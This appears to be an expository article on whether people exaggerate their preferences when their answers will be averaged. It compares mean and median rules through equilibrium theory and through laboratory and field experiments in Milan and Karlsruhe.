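# Do people state more extreme preferences when they know their input will be averaged?

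## What is being asked, and how it can be tested

When a group has to settle on one number, it often asks each member for a number and takes the average. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism*, list reviews of academic papers, students' evaluations of teaching and expert judgements of engineering risk among the settings where this is usual. A well-known weakness of averaging is that someone who knows it will be used can pull the result towards their own view by overstating it. How often people do this is harder to measure than it looks, because people also give extreme answers for several other reasons.

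The usual example is the temperature of a shared office, which *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019) also uses. Suppose five workers share a room with a thermostat that runs from 15 to 30 degrees Celsius, and the office manager sets it to the average of their requests. The workers would like 18, 20, 21, 22 and 24 degrees. If they all ask for what they want, the manager sets the room to 21. But the worker who wants 24 can ask for 30, a temperature nobody in the room would enjoy, and raise the average to 22.2. That is still too cold for this worker but better than 21.

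### Rules, peaks and sincere answers

An aggregation rule is a procedure for turning many individual answers into one result. The mean rule averages all the answers. The median rule takes the middle answer once they are sorted (with an even number of answers, usually the average of the two middle ones). The median of the five honest requests is 21 degrees, and it stays at 21 when the warmth-loving worker asks for 30 instead of 24, because both are above the middle. A trimmed mean is a compromise between these rules. It averages the answers left after the organisers drop a fixed number of the highest and lowest. Dropping one request at each end of the office's list leaves 20, 21 and 22.

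The mean rule needs a scale on which the distances between values are meaningful, while the median rule needs only an order. Temperature meets the stricter requirement, as Dietrich and List (2026) show in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*. Averaging several Celsius readings and converting the result to Fahrenheit gives the same answer as converting first and then averaging, so the average means the same thing on either scale. Grades such as A, B and C, or verdicts such as "unlikely" and "likely", have only an order, so they have a median but no average unless somebody decides how far apart they are.

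A person's peak is the result they most want. Their preferences are single-peaked if they like a result less the further it is from the peak in either direction. Formally, if *u*(*x*) is how much the person likes result *x* and *p* is their peak, then *u*(*x*′) < *u*(*x*″) whenever *x*′ < *x*″ ≤ *p* or *p* ≤ *x*″ < *x*′. The condition only compares results on the same side of the peak, so a worker whose peak is 21 degrees may mind 19 far more than 24. The condition is reasonable for thermostats, but it fails for someone who wants the town to build a whole bridge or no bridge, because spending half the money is the worst result for them.

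A sincere answer equals the person's peak. Strategic exaggeration is an answer more extreme than the peak, given to move the result towards the peak. Economists call a rule strategy-proof if nobody can ever gain by answering insincerely, and the median rule is strategy-proof when preferences are single-peaked. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019) credits the economist Hervé Moulin with working out which rules are strategy-proof for such preferences, and names the ordinary median as the best-known of them.

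Pivotality is how much one person's answer can change the result. Puppe and Rollmann (2022), in *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations*, measure it as the distance between the lowest and highest results that one person can bring about while everyone else's answers stay the same. Under the mean rule, this is the length of the scale divided by the number of people. Each of the five workers can shift the temperature by up to 3 degrees, whatever the others ask for, and each worker in an office of a hundred could shift it by up to 0.15. Under the median rule, pivotality depends on the other answers. The other four workers ask for 18, 20, 21 and 22, so the worker who wants 24 can set the result anywhere from 20 to 21. If the other four all asked for 21, that worker could not change the result. If two of them asked for 15 and two for 30, that worker alone would choose the temperature.

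### Galton's objection to the average

In *One Vote, One Value*, a letter to *Nature* of 28 February 1907, the statistician Francis Galton objected to using averages when a group must agree on a sum of money (Galton, 1907). According to Karl Pearson's biography, *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, the letter considers a jury assessing damages and a council or committee fixing a sum for some purpose, and its principle is that each member should have the same authority as every other. Galton thought an average violates this principle because it gives, in the words Pearson quotes in the chapter *Statistical Investigations*, "a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness."

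Galton wanted the median instead, because a majority of the voters would reject any other figure as too low or too high. In a second letter that March, Galton (1907) added that removing one answer shifts the median by half a place at most, but may change the mean a great deal in a small group.

The objection to the mean is about authority more than accuracy. Galton's own data came from a competition in which some 800 people guessed the weight of an ox. The true weight was 1,198 lb, the median guess was 1,207 lb and the mean was 1,197 lb, so the mean was slightly more accurate. But the competitors were trying to guess a weight and, unlike a jury, had no reason to care where the average fell. In the mean's defence, it treats people equally in one sense, since every answer has the same weight in the sum. Li and colleagues note that some organisations choose the mean knowingly, partly because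 they think people with outlying views deserve a voice.

Galton's crank presumably believes in the wild figure. But if a rule lets wild figures move the result further, it also gives sensible people a reason to exaggerate.

The same problem arises in public-input processes, which are organised ways of asking members of the public what a policy or an AI system's behaviour should be, and in training a model on people's ratings of its answers. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) describes a rater who thinks an answer deserves a 3. By giving a lower rating, the rater pulls the average down to 4, instead of the 5 that an honest rating would give, while the median stays at 6. If raters behave like this, an average partly measures who exaggerated most. But a developer who discards extreme ratings as manipulation will lose people's real opinions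 if the raters were honest.

### Five sources of extreme answers

Suppose the office next asks about noise, on a scale from 0 (no rules) to 10 (silence), and ten people reply. Four write 0, two write 5 and four write 10. At least five quite different explanations would fit this two-peaked distribution.

The plainest is that people hold extreme views. Four of them want no rules, four want silence, and everybody has answered sincerely.

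Or all ten may be moderates, with peaks at 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 7. They have heard that the manager will average the forms, so everyone below 5 writes 0 and everyone above 5 writes 10. Nobody can then do better by changing only their own answer, which economists call an equilibrium. This is strategic exaggeration, the only one of the five stories that depends on the answers being averaged.

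The same ten moderates might fill in the same forms without thinking about the average. Someone with a peak of 7 who has spent the week beside a loud colleague may write 10 because it feels good. This is an expressive answer, given for the satisfaction of saying it, whatever its effect on the result.

Discussion could also explain the extreme answers. Perhaps the people who lean towards quiet have been having lunch together for a month, and so have the people who lean the other way. Psychologists call it group polarization when a group's members shift, after discussion, further in the direction they already leaned. In that case, their peaks would have moved to 0 and 10 before the forms arrived, and their answers would be sincere.

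The last possibility is that the ten people who returned the form are a poor sample. Forty people work in the office, and the other thirty may have peaks between 3 and 7 and not care enough to respond.

| Source of the extreme answers | What people want | What they would write if the manager announced the median rule |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme views | 0, 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 10, 10, 10, 10 | The same answers |
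| Strategic exaggeration | 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7 | 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, if they are sincere |
| Expressive answering | 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7 | The same answers |
| Discussion beforehand | Moderate at first; 0, 5 or 10 by the time they answer | The same answers |
| Selective answering | Thirty moderates who stay silent, plus the ten who answer | The same answers, if the same people reply |

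The average is 5 in every row, and the moderates' true peaks also average 5. The result would therefore not help the manager either, but only because this office is so evenly balanced. Real data will often include a few people who sincerely hold extreme preferences, a few who exaggerate for tactical reasons and many who never replied.

### Isolating the effect of averaging

The last column of the table suggests a test that applies two rules, the average and the median, to the same preferences, tells people which rule applies to them, and compares their answers. The median is the natural second rule because exaggerating gains nothing under it. People must be told the rule, since nobody exaggerates to sway an average they don't know about. Telling only one group that the organisers will average the answers would be simpler but less informative, because people in the other group will guess the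 rule, and quite a few may guess averaging.

Even comparing the mean and median rules does not fully isolate the effect of the reward for exaggerating, because changing the rule also changes how likely one person's answer is to affect the result. If people answer more expressively when they feel that their answer hardly counts, and they feel this more strongly under the median rule, then expressive answers will be more common under that rule, and the comparison will understate how much people exaggerate under the mean rule.

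Researchers have two main ways of holding preferences fixed. The first is to give participants preferences by paying them more for some results than for others. Because nearly everyone wants more money, the experimenter knows exactly which results participants prefer. The method derives from work by the economist Vernon Smith, including *Experimental economics* (1976).

De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues (2018), in *A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible*, tested this with students in Milan. Each session had 21 participants. The computer assigned each of them a position between 0 and 20, each then chose a number in the same range, and the result was the average of those numbers. A participant's payoff in a round was 20 minus the distance between the result and their position. Someone at position 14 who chose 14 was sincere, while someone who chose 20 was strategic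 in the strictest sense. The researchers set aside people at 0, 10 or 20, for whom the sincere and strategic choices coincide. The instructions did not mention voting or parties.

Because the experimenter knows every participant's peak, testing one rule is enough to measure how far answers stray from it. Marchese and Montefiori (2011), in *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, studied the mean rule in this way. Showing that averaging causes the straying requires a second rule for comparison, since participants may misread instructions or try things out under any rule. De Sinopoli and colleagues later added a treatment with 84 new students in which only the rule changed, from mean to median. The two groups were well but not exactly matched. About 46 per cent of the students in the comparable mean treatment had taken a course in game theory, against about 30 per cent in the median treatment,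 and under the mean rule those who had taken one were more likely to vote strategically.

Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, designed their experiment to compare the two rules. Groups of five divided 100 units of money among three projects. The sets of peaks, the information about other people's peaks and the number of rounds were the same under both rules. The medians for the three projects need not add up to the budget, so the researchers scaled them to fit. The scaled median is no longer strategy-proof, so a participant in the right position can occasionally gain by misreporting.

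Assigned preferences show whether people can see the incentive and will act on it when money is at stake. They are a poor guide to what the same people would do with a conviction, because people don't feel dishonest misreporting a number that a computer has just given them, and the number isn't a view they want to express. Smith also attached qualifications to the theory, including that participants may care about what others earn or enjoy the game for its own sake, in which case the payments no longer determine what they want.

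The second design leaves people with their own preferences and assigns the rule at random. In a field experiment run in July 2017 and published in 2022, Puppe and Rollmann invited 510 students in Karlsruhe to divide real donations between a campus bicycle workshop and a campus garden. They formed 30 groups of 17, each with 100 euros, and assigned half of the students to the mean rule and half to the median rule. The invitation e-mail explained how the organisers would calculate the result. Because the assignment was random, the two halves should have had similar preferences on average, so a wider spread of votes under the mean rule would point to exaggeration.

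This is much closer to a real consultation, but it has several limitations as a test. Only 140 of the 510 students completed a vote, 74 under the mean rule and 66 under the median rule, which is enough to reveal a large difference between the rules but may miss a modest one. Turnout was voluntary, so the rule could in principle have affected who voted as well as how. Students who truly wanted all the money to go to the workshop had no room to exaggerate, which shrinks any difference further. As Puppe and Rollmann acknowledge, nobody can tell whether a particular vote of 100 euros was sincere. They asked voters afterwards whether they had voted truthfully and, if not, what they had really wanted. That helps somewhat, although people who have just exaggerated may not admit it.

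## Why an average rewards exaggeration

Both designs need a benchmark, namely what people would answer if they cared only about the result. Under the mean rule this takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose *n* people answer on a scale from 0 to *Q*. One of them has the peak *p*, and everyone else's answers add up to *T*. If this person answers *s*, the average is (*T* + *s*)/*n*, which equals *p* when

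*s* = *np* − *T*.

So the best answer is *n* times the peak minus the sum of the others' answers. The best available answer is *Q* if that number is above *Q*, and 0 if it is below 0. Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, generalize this to voters with unequal weights, such as taxpayers who choose where their own taxes go.

In the shared office, the other four requests add up to 81 for the worker who wants 24 degrees. To bring the average to 24, that worker would have to request 5 × 24 − 81 = 39, but the thermostat stops at 30. For the colleague who wants 22, the other requests add up to 83 if everyone else is honest, so asking for 5 × 22 − 83 = 27 makes the average exactly 22. The worker who wants 21 has no reason to exaggerate, because the honest average is already 21.

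But this last worker's best request changes once the other two exaggerate. If the others request 18, 20, 27 and 30, the formula gives 5 × 21 − 95 = 10, so the worker, who wants 21 degrees, should now ask for the lowest setting, 15.

### Knowing the side is enough

In most cases, people can use the formula without knowing exactly what everyone else will answer. One person can move the average by only *Q*/*n*, so it must fall between *T*/*n* and (*T* + *Q*)/*n*. If the person's peak is above this range, every increase in their answer brings the average closer to it, so they should answer *Q* no matter how far above the range their peak is.

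When a hundred people answer on a scale from 0 to 100, each person can move the average by at most one point. Someone who wants the average to be 70, and is sure it will fall between 40 and 60, should therefore answer 100. They don't need to know exactly where the average will fall or how strongly the others feel. Only someone whose preferred average might lie within the one-point range they can reach needs a more careful calculation.

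People who don't know whether the average will land above or below what they want may have a reason not to exaggerate. Suppose someone in a group of five wants 50, and thinks the other four are equally likely to answer 0, 0, 0, 100 or 0, 100, 100, 100. Answering 100 gives an average of 40 or 80, and answering 0 gives 20 or 60, so either extreme misses by 10 or 30 points. Answering 50 gives 30 or 70, which always misses by 20. Someone who prefers a certain miss of 20 to an even chance of 10 or 30 will therefore answer 50.

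This sort of hedging disappears in large groups. In *The Bayesian Average Voting Game with a Large Population*, Renault and Trannoy (2005) analysed voters who know their own preferred outcome but only the probabilities of other people's. They assumed that voters mind each extra point of distance from their preferred outcome more than the last. In equilibrium, people who prefer low outcomes answer at the bottom of the scale, people who prefer high outcomes answer at the top, and those in some range between may give less extreme answers. As the group grows and each person's weight shrinks, this range narrows to nothing. One answer then moves the average too little to fine-tune it, so a person can usefully choose only which direction to push. Keeping other people's views secret therefore does little to prevent exaggeration in a large vote.

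### Where the exaggeration stops

If everyone exaggerates, the result settles where nobody can gain by changing their answer. Renault and Trannoy (2005) proved in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* that when people know each other's peaks, there is exactly one equilibrium result. Everyone whose peak is above it answers *Q*, and everyone whose peak is below it answers 0. Only someone whose peak equals the result may answer in between, so if all the peaks differ, at most one person does.

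To find the result, imagine that everyone starts at 0 and that people switch to *Q* one at a time, beginning with the person with the highest peak. Each switch raises the average by *Q*/*n*. The switching stops when the next person does not want a higher average. If a full switch would push the average past someone's peak, that person instead chooses an answer between 0 and *Q* that brings the average to their peak.

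Suppose five people want a group average of 10, 30, 45, 60 and 90 on a scale from 0 to 100. Their sincere answers would average 47. Now suppose they all start at 0 and adjust their answers in turn. The person who wants 90 switches to 100, which raises the average to 20, and the person who wants 60 does the same, which raises it to 40. The person who wants 45 needs a slightly higher average, but answering 100 would push it to 60. They answer 5 × 45 − 200 = 25 instead, which brings the average to 45. The other two stay at 0 because the average is already higher than they want.

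The equilibrium answers are therefore 0, 0, 25, 100 and 100. Four of the five people are at an endpoint and even the fifth has understated their peak by 20 points, but the average has moved by only 2 points.

The result also equals the median of a list containing the *n* peaks and the *n* − 1 fixed points *Q*/*n*, 2*Q*/*n* and so on up to (*n* − 1)*Q*/*n*. For the five people above, the fixed points are 20, 40, 60 and 80. The nine numbers in order are 10, 20, 30, 40, 45, 60, 60, 80 and 90, so the median is 45.

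The fixed points are the averages that arise when one, two, three or four of the five people answer 100 and the rest answer 0. Counting shows why the formula works. Suppose *k* people answer *Q* and the rest answer 0, so that the result is *kQ*/*n*. Then *k* peaks and *n* − 1 − *k* fixed points are above the result, and *n* − *k* peaks and *k* − 1 fixed points are below it. Both groups contain *n* − 1 numbers, so the result is in the middle of the list. The same count works when the result is somebody's peak.

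Renault and Trannoy point out that this formula belongs to the family of medians that Moulin had shown to be strategy-proof. If the organisers asked people for their peaks and applied the formula themselves, people could answer honestly and the result would be the same. They also credit the economist Bilodeau with showing that no group of voters could all do better than in the equilibrium by agreeing to change their answers together.

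### When the result moves

Let the five peaks be 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, still on a scale from 0 to 100. The sincere mean is 30. Suppose instead that everyone starts at 0. If the person who wants 50 switches to 100, the average rises to 20. If the person who wants 40 also switches, it rises to exactly 40. The other three want a lower average, so they stay at 0, and the equilibrium answers are 0, 0, 0, 100 and 100.

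The average rises because the people pushing it up have more room to exaggerate than the people pushing it down. The people who want 50 and 40 can add 50 and 60 points to their answers, while the other three can subtract only 10, 20 and 30. The net change of 50 points raises the average of the five answers by 10. With the earlier peaks, upward exaggeration added 50 points and downward exaggeration subtracted 60, so the two nearly cancelled out.

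When most peaks are near one end of the scale, exaggeration therefore tends to pull the result towards the middle. Renault and Trannoy proved a version of this for large groups with equal weights. If fewer people hold each higher peak, the equilibrium result is at least as high as the sincere mean. The result can also move away from the middle, as it did with the earlier peaks, when it went from 47 to 45.

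Renault and Trannoy also calculated how far exaggeration can move the result in a large group. If the sincere mean is a fraction *m* of the scale, the equilibrium result is between 1 − √(1 − *m*) and √*m*. On a scale from 0 to 100, a sincere mean of 50 can therefore become anything from about 29 to 71. They give 21 points as the largest possible shift for any mean, but their bounds allow 25. For example, suppose half of the people want 0 and half want 50. Those who want 0 cannot exaggerate, the others all answer 100, and the result is 50 instead of the sincere mean of 25.

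Renault and Trannoy take the bounds as a partial defence of averaging. If 51 people want 0 and 49 want 100, nobody can exaggerate, and the average is 49 while the median is 0. But averaging does not always come closer than the median to the mean of people's true preferences. In another of their examples, 60 per cent of people have preferred values spread evenly between 0 and 40, and the rest all want 40. The mean of those preferences is 28, the median is about 33, and the equilibrium result under averaging is 40.

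Exaggeration also removes one of the main reasons for choosing an average. Renault and Trannoy show that a distinctive property of the sincere mean is that it stays the same when one person's peak rises and another's falls by the same amount. The sincere mean therefore reflects how far apart people's peaks are, as well as their order. In equilibrium, most of the information about distance is lost. If the peaks are 10, 30, 45, 60 and 90, and the person who wants 90 decides they want 50 instead, the sincere mean falls from 47 to 39. The equilibrium result stays at 45, because this person answers 100 in either case.

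### Changing the ends of the scale

Because most people answer at an endpoint, the result depends on where the organisers put the endpoints. The table shows the equilibrium for peaks of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 when the scale starts at 0 and only its top changes.

| Top of the scale | Equilibrium answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0, 0, 30, 60, 60 | 30 |
| 80 | 0, 0, 0, 80, 80 | 32 |
| 100 | 0, 0, 0, 100, 100 | 40 |
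| 300 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 250 | 50 |

Nobody in this group wants more than 50, so honest people would give the same answers on all four scales and the average would always be 30. An organiser can raise the equilibrium result by 10 points by printing 100 instead of 60 at the top of the form, even though nobody's preferences change. If the top is 300, the person with the highest peak gets exactly the result they want, and nobody else can move it closer to their own peak. If the scale had no upper or lower limit, there would be no equilibrium, because any two people with different peaks could each keep changing their answers to return the average to their own peak.

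Some governments already limit answers in this way. Renault and Trannoy give the example of Spain and Italy, which let taxpayers direct part of their income tax to the church but cap the share. In their model, a cap shrinks all the fixed points in proportion, so it can only lower the equilibrium result or leave it unchanged. A floor has the opposite effect. They suggest using caps and floors to adjust how far an average favours a minority, but acknowledge that a cap rules out any higher result, even if everybody wants one.

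### Three or more projects

These results cover any decision about a single number, including how to split a budget between two projects, since one project's share determines the other's. With three projects, a person who wants to take money from one must also decide where to put it, and the best choice depends on what the other participants do.

A person's best answer may even favour a project that is not their favourite. In Puppe and Rollmann's laboratory experiment, one participant wanted to split 100 units among three projects as 30, 15 and 55. In the equilibrium the researchers expected people to look for, the result is 20, 20 and 60, so the third project already has more than this participant wants and only the first has too little. The participant's best answer is therefore to give all 100 units to the first project.

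There can also be several equilibria with different results. In *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games*, Becker, Fries and colleagues (2025) treat the average as giving each person an equal share of the budget to spend. They assume that each person wants to minimize the total difference, in euros, between the projects' funding and their ideal. A set of answers is then an equilibrium exactly when nobody gives money to a project that already has more than they want. Many sets of answers can meet this condition.

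Some equilibria are bad for everyone. Rollmann's doctoral thesis, *Voting over Resource Allocation*, gives an example with three voters dividing 100 euros among three projects. Their ideal budgets are (30, 10, 60), (10, 30, 60) and (20, 20, 60), so all three agree that the third project should get 60. In one equilibrium they answer (10, 0, 90), (0, 10, 90) and (50, 50, 0), and the average is (20, 20, 60). In another they answer (90, 0, 10), (0, 90, 10) and (0, 0, 100), and the average is (30, 30, 40), which all three like less.

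In the bad equilibrium, no voter can get a better result by changing only their own vote. The first voter wants less for the second project but already gives it nothing. Moving money from the first project to the third wouldn't help them, because the first project now has exactly the 30 euros they want for it, and each euro moved would do as much harm there as good on the third project. The third voter already gives everything to the third project.

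This trap depends on people counting every euro equally. If they minded large shortfalls more than proportionally, the first voter would leave the first project a euro short to help a project that is 20 euros short, and this would no longer be an equilibrium. The example proves that averaging can go wrong for everybody with three projects, but it doesn't show that this is likely. Becker and colleagues suggest that organisers who know people's preferences could coordinate their answers by computing an equilibrium and advising each person how to answer.

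### Large groups and the cost of misreporting

In a group of *n* people, moving one answer by *d* points moves the average by *d*/*n*. Someone who wants 70 but answers 100 raises the average by 6 points in a group of five, by 0.3 points in a group of a hundred and by 0.003 points in a group of ten thousand. For a person who cares only about the result, 100 is the best answer whatever the group's size, because even a gain of 0.003 points is better than nothing.

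That conclusion holds only if people lose nothing by misreporting, which Rollmann explicitly assumes. Many people dislike giving a false answer, or find it a nuisance to work out a useful one. Suppose a person's satisfaction falls by one unit for each point between the result and their peak, and by *c* units for each point between their answer and their peak. Exaggerating by one more point then raises their satisfaction by 1/*n* and lowers it by *c*. They should exaggerate as far as is useful if *c* is less than 1/*n*, and be honest if it is more. If *c* is 0.02, for example, they should exaggerate in groups smaller than 50 and be honest in larger ones.

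People might instead be equally averse to any false answer, however large the exaggeration. Suppose that, to avoid misreporting, a person would accept a result half a point further from their peak, and that the result will fall below their peak whatever they report. On a scale from 0 to 100, someone who wants 90 can raise the average of a group of *n* people by at most 10/*n* by exaggerating, so they answer honestly once the group has more than 20 members. Someone who wants 60 can exaggerate by up to 40 points, so they keep exaggerating until the group reaches 80. If the aversion rises with the square of the exaggeration, the exaggeration shrinks gradually as the group grows, halving each time the group doubles in size.

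Economists call people "partially honest" if they tell the truth whenever doing so makes the result no worse for them. This preference for honesty is too weak to prevent exaggeration when each person gives a single number and the numbers are averaged, because honesty nearly always makes the result at least slightly worse for somebody who could exaggerate. Partially honest people would therefore choose the endpoints like everyone else. A dislike of lying prevents this only if it outweighs the gain from exaggerating, though in a large group that gain is so small that a slight dislike is enough.

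Renault and Trannoy cite a 2004 theorem by Ehlers, Peters and Storcken that supports averaging in large votes. The theorem uses a weaker requirement than strategy-proofness, which means that no voter can gain by misreporting their preference. The weaker requirement is suited to large groups. If there are at least five voters and preferences meet some conditions, the average is the only rule that satisfies this requirement, treats all voters alike and always follows a unanimous vote.

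However, the gain from exaggerating does not always shrink as the group grows. If a village of 100 people has 10,000 euros to divide and a town of 10,000 people has a million, each resident's answer controls 100 euros in both places. Each answer controls a much smaller percentage of the budget in the town, but residents who care about euros rather than percentages have as much reason to exaggerate there as in the village.

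The two accounts therefore make different predictions about group size. If people care only about the result, endpoint answers should be at least as common in a group of a thousand as in a group of five. If they also dislike misreporting, and the value of moving the result by one point stays the same, their answers should move back towards their true preferences as the group grows. Raising the stakes should then increase exaggeration again. Endpoint answers in a large group would not be enough to show which account is right, since some of them may be expressive. In a group of five, where one person can move the result by a fifth of the scale, both accounts predict a good deal of exaggeration unless people find lying very unpleasant.

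## Laboratory tests of averaging

Participants in laboratory experiments exaggerate a great deal under the mean rule, but less than they would in equilibrium. The amount of exaggeration depends mainly on whether they have seen earlier results and how hard it is to work out a useful answer.

### How much exaggeration appears

In the Milan experiment by De Sinopoli and colleagues, 168 students chose numbers under the mean rule. The equilibrium choice was 0 for students with positions below 10 and 20 for those with positions above 10. The researchers told half of the students that each of the 21 positions belonged to exactly one person in the room. The other half knew only that the computer had drawn the positions at random and that several people might share a position.

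Among the half of students who knew how the positions were spread, 44.4 per cent of choices were at the predicted end of the scale and 8.9 per cent were exactly sincere. Among the other half, the figures were 44.0 and 8.2 per cent. Knowing the spread therefore made almost no difference, which fits the theory, since students only needed to guess which side of their own position the average would fall on.

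A student who picked whole numbers at random would choose the predicted end about 5 per cent of the time, and their own position equally often. Students chose the predicted end about nine times as often as chance would predict, and their exact position less than twice as often. Nearly half of all choices were neither. Even when the researchers allowed a margin of one point, so that a student at 14 who chose 19 counted as strategic and one who chose 13 counted as sincere, more than a third of choices still fit neither category. Some were probably partial exaggerations, and others were experiments or mistakes.

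Few students were consistently honest. Half of the informed students chose their own position in at most 4 per cent of rounds, and 35 per cent never did.

The exaggeration barely affected the result. The average settled close to 10, which is also what 21 honest people with preferences spread evenly from 0 to 20 would produce. Anyone who saw only the results would have had no reason to suspect insincere answers.

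An earlier experiment by Marchese and Montefiori found a milder effect. Participants voted on the quantity of a public good, to help settle a disagreement among theorists about how much strategic bias to expect. Renault and Trannoy report that participants did not strongly misrepresent their preferences and that the result fell between the sincere and the strategic outcomes. However, Puppe and Rollmann cite the same experiment as evidence that people exaggerate when the best answer is easy to see. Both readings may be right, because an intermediate result can come from everybody exaggerating a little or from some people exaggerating as far as they can. A working paper on the experiment, *Mean voting rule and strategical behavior* (Marchese and Montefiori, 2005), also considers what voters know and compares the mean rule with the median.

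### Who goes to the end of the scale

In Milan, the students whose positions were already near an end were the most likely to choose it.

| Position | Predicted endpoint chosen, positions known | Predicted endpoint chosen, positions unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 and 17–19 ("extremists") | 58% | 62% |
| 4–7 and 13–16 ("moderates") | 44% | 42% |
| 8, 9, 11 and 12 ("centrists") | 23% | 24% |

This is the opposite of what one would expect from the payments. If the average is near 10, a student at 12 who chooses 20 raises the average by 8/21, or about 0.38 points. A student at 18 who chooses 20 raises it by only 0.10 points. At 15 cents a point, exaggerating in a round that counted for payment was worth about 6 cents to the first student and 1.4 cents to the second.

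Different expectations about the average do not seem to explain the centrists' choices. In the first five rounds, De Sinopoli and colleagues asked students, after each choice, to guess the average of everyone else's numbers. The guesses did not seem to depend on the student's own position. Many students who expected an average of 10 still chose a number near the middle or even the opposite end of the scale.

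The researchers suggest instead that some people like to vote for the result they expect, and that they lose less by doing so if they are near the centre. This explanation works only if students near the centre are less sure which way to push the average. If the average is certain to stay below 12, a student at 12 who chooses 10 instead of 20 loses the same half point as a student at 18 who does so. But a student at 12 who expects an average of 10 may well worry that it will be 13, while a student at 18 can be almost certain that pushing upwards is right.

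People may also dislike large misreports more than small ones. Someone willing to overstate their position by three points, but not by eight, will report the end of the scale if their true position is 18 but not if it is 12. The rates in the table fit both explanations, and the experiment was not designed to distinguish between them.

Women were less likely than men to choose the predicted endpoint. De Sinopoli and colleagues mention research in which women lie less than men, and suggest that some students may have seen an exaggerated number as a lie. This explanation is speculative, because the instructions never presented a student's position as an opinion. The researchers found no clear effect of age or of studying economics.

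### Learning to exaggerate

Each student in Milan played 25 rounds in five blocks. In the first block, the computer gave everyone a new position each round and did not reveal the average. In each of the next three blocks, students kept the same position for five rounds and saw the average after each round. In the last block, they still saw the average, but their position changed every round.

In the five rounds without feedback, only about a quarter of choices were at the predicted endpoint, and the share did not rise. Once students could see the average, the share rose quickly. The table shows results for the group that did not know how the positions were spread.

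| Block | First two rounds | Last two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| First with feedback | 30% | 51% |
| Second with feedback | 39% | 60% |
| Third with feedback | 46% | 58% |

The share fell each time students received a new position. Many had apparently learned that a high number worked well at a position such as 14, without seeing the general principle they needed to choose well at 6. In the fully informed group, the drop between blocks was not statistically significant.

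But students had also learned something that applied across positions. In the last block, when their positions changed every round, they chose the predicted endpoint about as often as they had on average in the three fixed-position blocks, and much more often than before they had any feedback.

Sincere voting declined even faster in Puppe and Rollmann's budget experiment in Karlsruhe. When participants knew only their own peaks, 21 per cent of votes under the mean rule were exactly sincere in the first round with a new set of peaks, and 2 per cent in the fifth. After each round, participants knew the result and their own vote, so they could calculate the vote that would have been best if nobody else changed theirs, without working out an equilibrium. From the second round on, 47 per cent of votes matched this best vote exactly.

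### Insincerity under the median rule

People also answer insincerely when they have nothing to gain from it. When De Sinopoli and colleagues replaced the mean with the median, sincerity became the best policy for every student. Yet only 19.6 per cent of choices were exactly sincere, about twice the share under the mean rule. Experience did not raise the share, which was between 17 and 23 per cent in the blocks with feedback.

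Most of the insincere choices under the median rule did no harm. Suppose the last median was 10 and a student's position is 14. If the median stays at 10, the student gets the same result by choosing 11, 14 or 20. In the blocks where students kept their positions, between 48 and 61 per cent of choices were on the same side of the last median as the student's position but not equal to that position. Students may have been following a rule of thumb such as "the result is too low, so go higher", which is profitable under the mean rule and usually harmless under the median rule.

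Block's doctoral thesis at Karlsruhe, *Single-Peaked Preferences* (2014), had already compared the mean and median rules in a laboratory vote on a single number. Puppe and Rollmann report that their results confirm Block's finding that, under the median rule, many people who could not change the result voted insincerely, even though an honest vote would have served them equally well.

In their experiment, 19 per cent of votes under the scaled median were exactly sincere, against 6 per cent under the mean rule. These figures are close to those from Milan, although the tasks were very different. About 60 per cent of votes under the median would have served the voter as well as any other vote if everyone else had been honest. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that people are "partially honest". Some participants said afterwards that they had misreported to irritate the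 others.

In each set of peaks (the participants' preferred outcomes), one participant could decide the result if the others voted sincerely. When everyone could see all the peaks, these participants voted sincerely 42 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for the rest.

In both experiments, exactly sincere answers were 11 to 13 percentage points more common under the median rule than under the mean rule. That gap is a poor measure of how much averaging encourages exaggeration, because some of the insincere answers under the median came from people whose answers made no difference to the result, whereas nearly every answer affects the result under the mean. The distance between a vote and the voter's peak is more informative, because it distinguishes a slip of two units from a jump to the end of the scale. Puppe and Rollmann found that this distance was clearly larger under the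 mean rule.

### When the best answer is hard to find

The 120 participants in the Karlsruhe budget experiment stayed in the same groups of five throughout. Each group worked with three sets of peaks. For each set, participants first voted five times knowing only their own peak. The peaks were then reassigned, and participants voted three more times knowing everyone's. The payment fell steeply as the result moved away from a participant's peak, from 2 euros for an exact match to about half that for a total difference of four units.

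Under the mean rule, 36 per cent of the votes exactly matched the equilibrium that Puppe and Rollmann expected people to look for, and 49 per cent were at or near it. The share grew with repetition, as in Milan, but it also grew when participants learned the others' peaks, which it had not done in Milan. With three projects, people need to know more than which side of the average they are on to work out their best vote.

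For most participants, the equilibrium vote was the obvious one of giving everything to their favourite project. The equilibrium was harder to find in one of the four sets of peaks, where all five participants wanted the third project to get the most money, between 55 and 70 units. If they all gave everything to that project, it would get 100 units, more than any of them wanted. In equilibrium, three of them give everything to the third project, one gives everything to the first, and one gives everything to the second.

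Only 11 per cent of votes with these peaks matched the equilibrium, although 28 per cent were the best reply to the previous round's result. Votes also stayed closer to the voters' peaks than they did with the other three sets of peaks. Puppe and Rollmann estimate the difference at about 23 units on a distance scale from 0 to 200, after allowing for factors such as the round and what participants knew.

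The result agrees with experiments on ordinary elections. Van der Straeten (2010), in *Strategic, sincere, and heuristic voting under four election rules*, found that participants voted strategically when the calculations were not too demanding, and otherwise used rules of thumb or voted sincerely.

According to *How Do People Vote Under Instant Runoff Voting?* (Dellis and Kröger, 2024), supporters of instant runoff voting, in which voters rank the candidates, often argue that it is too complex to manipulate and that people will therefore vote sincerely. The Karlsruhe results give little reason to expect the same of averaged budgets. Exactly sincere votes were rare with all four sets of peaks, including the hard one. Participants who could not find the best vote exaggerated less, but they still did not vote sincerely.

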